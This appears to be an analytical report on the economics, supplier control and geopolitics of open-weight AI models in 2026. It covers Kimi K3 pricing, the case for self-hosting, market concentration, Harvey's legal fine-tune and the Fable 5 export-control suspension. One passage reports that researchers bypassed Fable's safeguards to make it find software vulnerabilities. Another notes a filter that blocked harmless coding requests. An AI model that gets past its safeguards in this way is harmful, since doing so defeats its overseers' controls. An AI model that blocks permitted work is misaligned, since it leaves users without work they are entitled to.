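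Longer tasks can use many more tokens. In a test of multi-step office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 wrote an average of 120,000 output tokens per task, against 42,000 for K2.6. At Moonshot's prices, the output for one task cost about $1.80 with K3 and $0.17 with K2.6, though K3 did the work much better. On the Intelligence Index, however, K3 used about a fifth fewer output tokens than K2.6. Buyers need to measure token use on their own tasks because they can't work it out from the price list or a general benchmark.

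If K3 put pressure on closed developers, their prices should have fallen after July. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it cut costs for some users but kept the base price at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announced a 20% cut for the next version, to $8 and $40. K3 may have contributed, but so may closed rivals and cheaper computing, and one company's prices are not enough to separate these causes. Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Axios in *The call for U.S. open sourced players* that costs were falling inside the closed labs.

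### When running the model in-house costs less

A company that downloads K3 can avoid hosts' prices altogether, but it has to pay for hardware and staff whether or not it uses them. Let *F* be that fixed monthly cost, *p* the price of a token from a supplier and *v* the extra cost of each token the company produces itself. Buying *N* tokens a month costs *pN*, and producing them costs *F* + *vN*. The two are equal when

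*N* = *F* / (*p* − *v*).

Above this number of tokens, running the model in-house is cheaper. If *v* is as high as *p*, it never is.

Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Nvidia B300 costs a large cloud company $2.26 per hour to own, so 64 of them cost about $105,600 for a month of 730 hours. If staff cost another $50,000, *F* is $155,600. The hourly figure is a total cost of ownership, and an idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so *v* is close to zero.

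The price *p* depends on the mix of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page shows a blended price of $2.31 per million tokens for K3, which matches Moonshot's list prices for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. The table uses this mix for three ways of buying tokens.

| Alternative to running K3 in-house | Price per million tokens | Break-even tokens per month | Share of the 64 chips' capacity |
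|---|---|---|---|
| K3 from the most popular offer on OpenRouter | $1.11 | 140 billion | 14% |
| K3 at Moonshot's list price | $2.31 | 67 billion | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.74 | 27 billion | 3% |

The last column uses SemiAnalysis' measurement of 6,083 tokens per second for each B300, or about one trillion tokens a month for 64 chips. The measurement comes from coding sessions in which most of the input was cached, and capacity would be lower for work with more output. The comparison with Fable 5.2 also treats tokens from both models as equally useful, which favours K3 on hard tasks.

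Even these small shares of capacity amount to large volumes of work. At 120,000 output tokens per task, 67 billion tokens a month is about 56,000 long office tasks, or some 2,700 every working day, which is more than most organisations have for one model.

The cost of each token, which is *F*/*N* when *v* is zero, rises quickly as use falls. At half of capacity, in-house tokens cost $0.30 per million. At 10% they cost $1.52, which is below Moonshot's price but not below that of the most popular offer on OpenRouter. At 5% they cost $3.04, and at 2% they cost $7.60, more than Fable 5.2 costs. A company that uses its chips only during a 40-hour working week leaves them idle three-quarters of the time.

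Hosts avoid much of this problem by combining the demand of many customers. They can also charge less to customers who are willing to wait. Doubleword, a host specialising in non-urgent work, charges $15 per million output tokens for an immediate answer from K3 and $7.50 for one within 24 hours.

The example understates the cost of running K3 in-house for an ordinary company, which pays more for chips than a cloud giant does. If the chips cost twice as much, the break-even point against Moonshot's price rises from 67 to 113 billion tokens. Prices also change after a company has committed to the hardware. K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has a blended price of $1.54. If it runs on the same chips, the break-even point at the original chip cost rises from 67 to 101 billion tokens. Running K3 in-house to save money therefore makes sense only for very heavy users, though others may do it for privacy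 or control.

### Shares of usage and revenue

No public source covers the whole market for AI models. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter because it sells access to both open and closed models and publishes how much people use each one. They estimated that it handles just under 1% of paid inference. From May to September 2025, open models processed an average of 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but earned only 4% of the revenue.

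By mid-2026 open models had overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that they generated 69.1% of the tokens from models he could classify. He doesn't give their share of revenue, but if open models still cost 16% as much as closed ones on average, 69% of the tokens would bring in roughly 26% of the revenue. The same calculation for 2025 gives 4%, which agrees with the figure Nagle and Yue found.

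OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to compare models and switch between them, so they probably use open models more than other buyers do. The data leave out anyone who runs a model on their own computers, which hides some use of open models. They also leave out chatbot subscriptions and companies that buy directly from a developer, which hides a great deal of spending on closed models. The 69% figure is good evidence that developers who can switch easily now choose open models for much of their work, but it is weak evidence about banks or hospitals with a contract for a closed model.

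Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US merger guidelines issued in 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The index for the ten largest developers on OpenRouter is about 4,300, calculated from Nagle and Yue's revenue figures for one week in September 2025. Anthropic earned $2.7 million, Google $831,000, OpenAI $359,000 and xAI $348,000. All the open developers together earned $142,000, of which DeepSeek earned $76,000. Anthropic's 62% share accounts for about 3,800 of the index points. One week on a platform popular with programmers is a narrow sample, and including ChatGPT subscriptions would give OpenAI a much larger share.

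If open models have since reached 26% of revenue and the closed developers kept the same proportions among themselves, the index would fall to between 2,500 and 3,200, depending on how the open developers divide their share. The market would still be highly concentrated even after this large shift.

The market for hosting K3 looks much less concentrated. If each of the 29 offers on OpenRouter is counted as a separate company, the index based on their shares of tokens is about 700. Only 20 companies are behind those offers, so the true figure is higher, but it is below 1,400 if no company has more than two offers. Open weights have produced a competitive market for serving a given model, but in the latest figures most of the revenue from developing models still went to a few companies.

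### Why customers still pay for closed models

Nagle and Yue looked for purchases in which a customer chose a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving all of these customers to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Scaling this up to the whole market, they estimated that the saving would have been $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method.

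This is the best available estimate of what open models could save, but it is probably too high. It scales up from less than 1% of the market and accounts only for price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may have good reasons for their choices, including brand trust, switching costs and wariness of foreign models. The estimate also holds closed prices fixed, although closed developers would surely cut them before losing so many customers. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which later signed the letter.

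Quality that benchmarks miss may explain much of the puzzle. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many recent improvements in closed models hardly show up on public tests, especially for long and specialised work. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, signed the letter, so this is a concession from a supporter of open weights.

Small differences in quality can be worth a lot. Fable 5 cost $1.80 more per task than K3 in July. If its better answer saves two minutes for an employee who costs $60 an hour, it saves $2 of labor, which more than covers the difference. For sorting thousands of routine emails, where either model would do, the extra $1.80 per task is wasted. Closed developers can therefore keep charging high prices for difficult work while losing routine work to open models.

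Developers of closed models also benefit from the delay before open models catch up. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model's score on GPQA, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. A closed developer can charge a premium during that time and then release a better model, so most of the price pressure falls on its older models.

To switch models, a company has to rewrite its instructions, test the results and perhaps get approval from its security staff. OpenRouter removes only the technical part of this work, by letting customers reach every model through one interface. Closed models still processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, which suggests that the technical part was not the main obstacle to switching.

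Competition between hosts also has little effect on the big cloud providers they rely on. These providers remain the main route to large business customers, according to Outlook Business' *China’s Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*, and they can earn money from both K3 and the closed models it competes with.

Competition between hosts does not lower what Nvidia charges for chips, which make up two-thirds of the monthly cost in the break-even example. Nvidia systems took the first four places in SemiAnalysis' comparison of the cost of running K3. The only other chip in the ranking, AMD's MI355X, cost $0.26 per million tokens, more than three times as much as the cheapest Nvidia system. Hosts competing on the price of K3 therefore all have a strong reason to buy from Nvidia.

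## Customer control and dependence on one supplier

In the letter on Nvidia's site, the signatories say they expect open weights to lower prices and keep customers from becoming "locked into a single provider". Customers who pay a host to run the model are only partly protected from lock-in.

| | Closed service | Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight model on the customer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
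| Who can see the data | The supplier | The host | Only the customer |
| Who can change the version | The supplier | The host, though another may still offer the old version | Only the customer |
| Who keeps fine-tuned weights | The supplier | The customer, if the host allows downloads | The customer |
| Who can end access | The supplier | The host, though others may offer the same model | Nobody remotely, though a government can forbid use |

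Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 had little say over their data or the version they used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company required 30-day retention of customer data to study attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. GitHub (2026), which offered Fable in its Copilot coding assistant, told users that the other Claude models there had no such requirement. Three weeks after Fable's release, Anthropic added a filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers could not keep the earlier version. A company with its own copy of a model can keep a tested version for as long as it likes, but its faults remain and its knowledge becomes outdated.

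### From Kimi K3 to a legal product

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, spent years sending its customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. On 20 August 2026, Harvey introduced a research preview of its own model, Tenet, which it made with the hosting company Fireworks by training Kimi K3 further on legal work.

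Harvey describes training the model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. The training set had about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short instruction of the kind a law firm partner might write, a set of client documents, and about 50 pass-or-fail criteria on average. The model made eight attempts at each task, searching the documents and drafting its answer without help. An older Kimi model graded the attempts. Each attempt earned a reward for the share of criteria it met and the number of legal issues it resolved, with a bonus for a perfect score. The training software then adjusted the model to make the better attempts in each group of eight more likely.

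K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Willison, and Harvey did not have to change them all. It used low-rank adaptation, a method that leaves each large table of weights *W* as it is and adds a correction made by multiplying two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. *B* and *A* together contain only about one million at the thickness Harvey chose, 64. The training still used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At SemiAnalysis' estimate of $2.26 an hour per chip, that comes to roughly $500,000, not including pay for staff or the legal experts who helped prepare the data.

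Fireworks AI published the main results. The first two tests come from Harvey's own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| LAB, tasks passed | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts, tasks passed | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
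| Cost per LAB task | $5.62 | $5.92 |

On these figures, the average cost of a passed LAB task fell from about $52 to $30. But Harvey designed LAB and trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure, so a large gain on it is unsurprising. The contracts test had only 50 tasks, so a gain of two percentage points is one task. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software, where the untrained K3 scored 67.5% instead of 58.8%, so training explains only 6.5 of the 15.2 points gained. The best evidence is the smaller gain on Redline Bench, because another company, Crosby, designed that test and Harvey ran it with Crosby's standard settings.

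Scores also vary greatly with the test set-up. Moonshot AI reports that the untrained K3 passed 26.7% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran LAB with its own set-up, more than Tenet passed in Harvey's test. Harvey's results show that a customer can improve an open model for its own line of work, but Tenet still failed four out of five LAB tasks.

The signatories also write that open weights let organisations own the value of their "accumulated knowledge". Tenet is not a test of this, because Harvey trained it without customer data. Harvey came closer to testing it in a separate experiment with a company called Engram, which trained Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, on about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The trained model met over 15% more of the grading criteria and needed 58% fewer tokens for the tasks it completed. A law firm that did the same with real files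 would have a model containing confidential information, which would be a strong reason to keep the weights on its own machines.

A customised model can lose value even if the customer owns it. Harvey scrapped an earlier legal model after general models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic beat it on a legal benchmark, according to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*. Harvey's practice tasks and grading criteria may keep their value longer than Tenet's weights, because Harvey can reuse the tasks and criteria to train a newer base model.

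### The Fable and Mythos interruption

The letter calls the few leading closed models "single points of failure", meaning components whose loss stops everything that depends on them. The usual remedy is a second supplier. If two suppliers are each down 1% of the time (about 88 hours a year) and fail independently, both are down at once for only about 53 minutes a year. A second supplier doesn't protect against an event that stops both.

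Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic, through GitHub Copilot, or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but one government order stopped access through all of them. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was only for selected cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

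The order to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

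Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied these to every foreign national, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

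Treating remote use of a model as an export was also new. In opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the department's export control bureau had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly notes that a Fable user receives only answers, not the weights. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

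The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so many customers had an easy substitute. The software company Cosmic automatically moved all its customers' AI agents from Fable to Opus 4.8 and reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that they had no downtime. Switching took more work for other companies. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that might call Fable, including through another company's software. It also advised them to check their customer contracts, data restrictions and testing procedures before moving work to another model.

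The episode supports the signatories in one respect. Buying a closed model through a different cloud gives no protection if every cloud depends on the same developer. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much around it. Losing an established model would have tested the argument better. Customers also could not have replaced Fable with an open model at the time, because K3, a comparable one, came out only in mid-July. The best fallback for many was Opus 4.8, another closed model from the same supplier.

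That same month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. A customer who bought from both closed developers still depended on Washington, because the government could restrict the newest models of either company.

Downloaded weights offer better protection from this kind of order because nobody can switch them off remotely. The export rules also exempt widely disseminated software, as Harvard Law Review notes, and a model that anyone can download seems to fit that exemption more easily than a service does. But the government could still forbid American companies to use particular weights, and a law-abiding business would then have to stop, as Fable's customers did. Given the July debate over Chinese models, a company that moved from Fable to K3 would have exchanged one political risk for another.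 After the interruption, Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggested that businesses might need either open models they can own or a policy of avoiding the newest models. A business could follow that policy with closed models too.

### What a contract can guarantee

A closed supplier can promise in a contract to delete a customer's data, run the model on machines reserved for that customer, or give notice before withdrawing it. Relying on such a contract is far easier for most businesses than finding 64 scarce chips and the staff to run them. But a contract can hardly require a supplier to defy a government order, and its terms may differ from one model to the next, as Fable's data retention rule did. If the supplier breaks a promise, the customer may get compensation but not the model's weights.

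In August 2026, OpenAI told the coding tool Cursor that it would stop supplying its models. SpaceX had acquired Cursor, and OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), dated 28 August, that Elon Musk's companies had a history of violating contracts and that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, but would not supply any new models in the meantime. Cursor's developers thus had far longer to prepare than Fable's users, though they would have missed OpenAI's next release. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since reversed the decision in a new deal with SpaceX. Cursor is now called Grok Build.

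Cursor was less exposed than it might have been. It said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic, and it already had a model that OpenAI could not withdraw, Composer 2, built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing how well candidate models knew code and how efficiently they ran, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It trained the model first on more code and then, by reinforcement learning, on programming tasks in a close copy of its product. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software in several programming languages. Its successor, Composer 2.5, has the same base, and OpenAI could not withdraw it either. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

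### Licences, hosts and undisclosed base models

Open-weight developers can restrict customers through licences. The one unusual condition in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, published in July 2025, was that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence keeps this rule and adds the requirement for separate agreements with larger hosts. Products that use K3 only within their own features are exempt from that requirement, and the exemption probably covers software like Harvey's.

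The $20 million threshold for hosts counts all of a company's revenue over twelve months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls it "comically low" because it applies to almost every cloud platform that resells models. A customer who wants to change hosts can therefore choose only among small hosts and those that have reached a deal with Moonshot. Moonshot cannot switch off K3, but it could make the model hard to buy as a service by refusing deals.

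The licence covers K3 and models made from it. Moonshot can still keep a later model closed or attach stricter terms to it, and K3's terms are already stricter than K2's. Moonshot also provides K3 without a warranty, so a company that runs the model itself has to deal with any faults on its own.

Hosts can add restrictions. Databricks forbids customers to use the Kimi models it offers, or their output, to build anything that competes with those models. Moonshot's K3 licence contains no such ban, so a Databricks customer has fewer rights than someone who downloads the weights. Changing hosts can also alter a model's behaviour slightly, because different systems round numbers differently. Fireworks AI advertises that it trains and runs models with the same arithmetic, so that a customised model behaves as it did in training. This is useful to Harvey, but it also means Harvey would have to retest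 Tenet before moving it to another host.

People who buy a product may not know which model it contains. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, and the connection came out only after Moonshot employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that "it was a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start. K3's licence would not reliably prevent a similar omission, because the display rule applies only to very large products and exempts those that use K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners. A company that wants to avoid Chinese models therefore has to ask each software supplier which base model it uses, and ask again whenever the supplier changes the product.

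## Chinese and American open models

The signatories expect openness to strengthen American leadership and restrictions to drive innovation overseas. Supporters of limits on Chinese models expect nearly the opposite.

The signatories argue that if Washington might limit open weights, an American company has less reason to spend heavily on training a model it plans to publish. By their reasoning, developers abroad still want a model they can download, so they choose a Chinese one and write their tools and products for it. That makes the model easier for the next developer to adopt, and American companies gradually lose influence over what the world builds on. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the United States bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

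The opposing argument is that if the government limited Chinese models, the American businesses that run them would need a replacement. Some would pay American open-weight developers, which could then afford to train better models. Supporters of limits also consider the current reliance on Chinese models harmful in itself. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that wide adoption creates dependencies that give the Chinese Communist Party leverage.

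These arguments concern different policies. Limits on Chinese models would leave American developers free to publish, but limits on all open weights would stop their releases too. The letter's request for restraint covers both policies.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot AI calls it the first open model of that size. Much of its network consists of 896 parts called experts, and the model effectively activates only 16 of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Using less than 2% of the experts per token keeps computing costs down, but a host still has to hold all of them in memory. K3 can process images as well as text and take in a million tokens at once, equal to several long novels.

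On 27 July, Moonshot released the weights for Kimi K3, along with a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to Lv (2026) in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Other developers can learn from the report and infrastructure without running K3.

Moonshot released the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a further-trained version of K3. He gives its size as 3 trillion parameters, but he may have rounded up, since Moonshot describes both models as "3T-class". Moonshot claims in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that the model improved most in coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

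Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index at launch. Only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher, at 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so highly compared with frontier models.

That position did not last. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported that Artificial Analysis had expected K3.1 Pro to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three. By 4 December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New closed models released over six weeks had apparently undone nearly all the progress.

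### How a gap in ability becomes a gap in months

Index points are hard to interpret, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from time to time. K3 scored 57 in July and K3.1 Pro, a better model, scored 55 in October. Analysts therefore often convert the gap into time. They take an open model's score, find the first day on which a closed model had reached it, and count the days since:

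lag = *t* − *T*(*s*),

where *s* is the open model's score, *T*(*s*) is the date when a closed model first scored at least *s*, and *t* is the date of the comparison.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which keeps one scale over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. American open models were therefore about three months behind Chinese ones and six months behind the closed frontier.

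The measured lag depends on which dates are used. K3.1 Pro was on sale 12 days before anyone could download it, and its lag was only 52 days if counted from the first sale. The lag is also smallest on release day and grows until a better open model appears. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If no better open model had appeared in the 100 days before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have risen steadily to 195 days and averaged 145, almost five months.

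The average lag looks worse than headlines about new releases suggest. Epoch AI, a research institute, used an index that combines many tests and found that the lag averaged four months from January 2026 to its latest update. The average difference in score was similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also put Chinese open models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In April, Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee on China that Chinese frontier capabilities were generally considered about seven months behind American ones.

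The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the larger figure is probably closer to what a buyer with unusual work will experience. The results Amazon (2026) published when it introduced Ergo also vary by test. K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, beating every closed model in the comparison, but it scored 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science, about half as much as Fable 5.2.

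A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. The closed frontier rose by roughly 14 points on the Progress Index in the 84 days between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, and by about 31 points in the next 93 days, to Fable 5.2's score of 368. K3.1 Pro's 31-point deficit therefore equals three months of progress at the autumn pace but six months at the summer pace. Raschka's figures cover only models on public sale, and closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

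### The House investigation

On 20 November 2026 two Republican House committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security, published a 50-page report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". They began their inquiry in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen asked how the companies used Chinese models, why they had chosen them and what contact they had with the developers, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. They added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry in July.

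All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff. In the foreword, published on the House Homeland Security Committee's site, the chairmen say they also reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics. These sources gave them details that no public dataset contains. But some of the frontier developers they consulted presumably compete with the Chinese models under investigation. The report is also the work of the two chairmen, so it can't be taken as the agreed view of both parties on their committees.

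IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports, based on company disclosures, that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that companies would increasingly adopt open models for this kind of routine, high-volume work.

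DoorDash told the chairmen that its engineers had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese companies. It had put 25 Chinese model families to "non-trivial" use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs per family, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That threshold is low for a company of DoorDash's size, since 25 families at that minimum would have cost $125,000 in total.

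Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. This supports the chairmen's finding that Chinese models are widely used but hard to track, because a company can download the weights without dealing with the developer. Developers' revenue figures therefore understate how much Americans use Chinese models.

In a July letter to DoorDash, House committee chairmen already acknowledged that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drove adoption of Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). They also concluded that the United States lacked an open-weight alternative at the price and performance businesses wanted. The best American open model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

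The chairmen warn against dependence on Chinese models by comparing them to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought this equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models could be even harder to remove, since anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Cursor, for example, used Kimi without disclosing it.

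DoorDash's evidence partly contradicts the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model also requires no work on thousands of radio towers. Finding every copy may be harder than replacing it. Only three companies answered the congressional inquiry, too few to show how hard it would be for everyone else, and the chairmen called their cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

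### Downloads, tokens and the 80% figure

As evidence about the wider economy, the chairmen say that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua had published the same percentage in July, attributing it to Hugging Face, in an article carried by Guangming Online, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The figures probably match because both came from Hugging Face.

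Chinese models had the largest share of downloads of any country, but not a majority. Downloads are a poor measure of how much the models are used, because a company can download a model once and use it to answer millions of customers, while an automated test may download the same model hundreds of times. Hugging Face also serves the whole world, so the figure is not an estimate of American use.

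Tokens are a better measure of work than downloads. The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But OpenRouter covers only a small, unrepresentative part of the market and doesn't record any use on Airbnb's servers. Downloads and tokens together show that Chinese models lead among open models, but they don't show what share of all AI use in the United States involves Chinese models.

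Since 2025, a claim has circulated that 80% of American AI startups use Chinese models. It comes from a remark to The Economist by Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which later signed the letter. Casado was talking about startups that sought funding from his firm and built on open models. He later explained that only about 20% to 30% of the startups used open models, and that roughly 80% of those used Chinese ones. That means about 16% to 24% of the startups used Chinese open models.

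Even the corrected range is one investor's impression of the companies that approached his firm. It predates K3, and the share may well be higher now. But the popular version of the claim was three to five times too high when it began to spread, because people left out that the figure applied only to startups already using an open model.

### Who pays for a model that is given away

Selling access to a published model recovers little of its training cost, so developers need other funding. In China, the state pays part of the cost. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing has tried to make such models cheaper to train. One step, set out in the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, is central control over where companies build data centres.

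The House chairmen describe more direct help. They write that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support leading Chinese developers as they run heavy losses. They also say that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They conclude that open release is a strategy to make other countries dependent.

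That conclusion does not follow from subsidies alone. Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to publish, as Moonshot's early history suggests, and Moonshot now wants companies that host its models to share their revenue. The chairmen regard such licence terms as the start of a "monetization phase", in which China begins to make money from the dependence it created. The same terms would make sense for a startup that needs to pay for its next model. In the meantime, any subsidy behind Qwen or Kimi lowers costs for the American companies that use them.

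China may also gain from openness at home. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, examines how open models reinforce China's industrial strength. According to The News's summary, Chinese factories and logistics networks adopt AI, their use of it generates real-world data, and the data helps improve the models. This works only where the data gets back to a developer. Airbnb's private copy of Qwen does not automatically send data to Alibaba, so adoption abroad contributes far less to this loop than adoption in China.

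In the United States, companies that sell other products, such as Nvidia and Meta, pay for most of the largest open models. Amazon has both chips and a cloud business to promote. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Amazon designed Ergo together with its own Trainium chips. Anyone may download the weights, but it was unclear how easily customers could initially run the model themselves, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

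Startups depend on investors and customers. Reflection, a New York company backed by Nvidia, has deals with several US government agencies and computing agreements worth billions of dollars (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Interconnects expects the long-term future of open models to depend more on economics than on ability. American sponsors are rich enough to compete with Chinese subsidies, but they could stop publishing once it no longer helps their main business.

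### American open models at the end of 2026

The supply of American open models improved quickly in the months after the letter. Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, on 15 October. Reflection published the weights of Beam, with 501 billion parameters, the next day. Amazon released Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. The table gives results from Amazon's announcement, with two Chinese models and one closed model for comparison. Higher scores are better.

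| Model | Developer | Coding (DeepSWE) | Professional work (AutomationBench-AA) | Science (Terminal-Bench Science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 77.9 | 73.3 | 35.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu, China | 69.5 | 62.2 | 5.7 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 74.2 | 70.0 | 21.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 67.3 | 45.6 | 2.9 |
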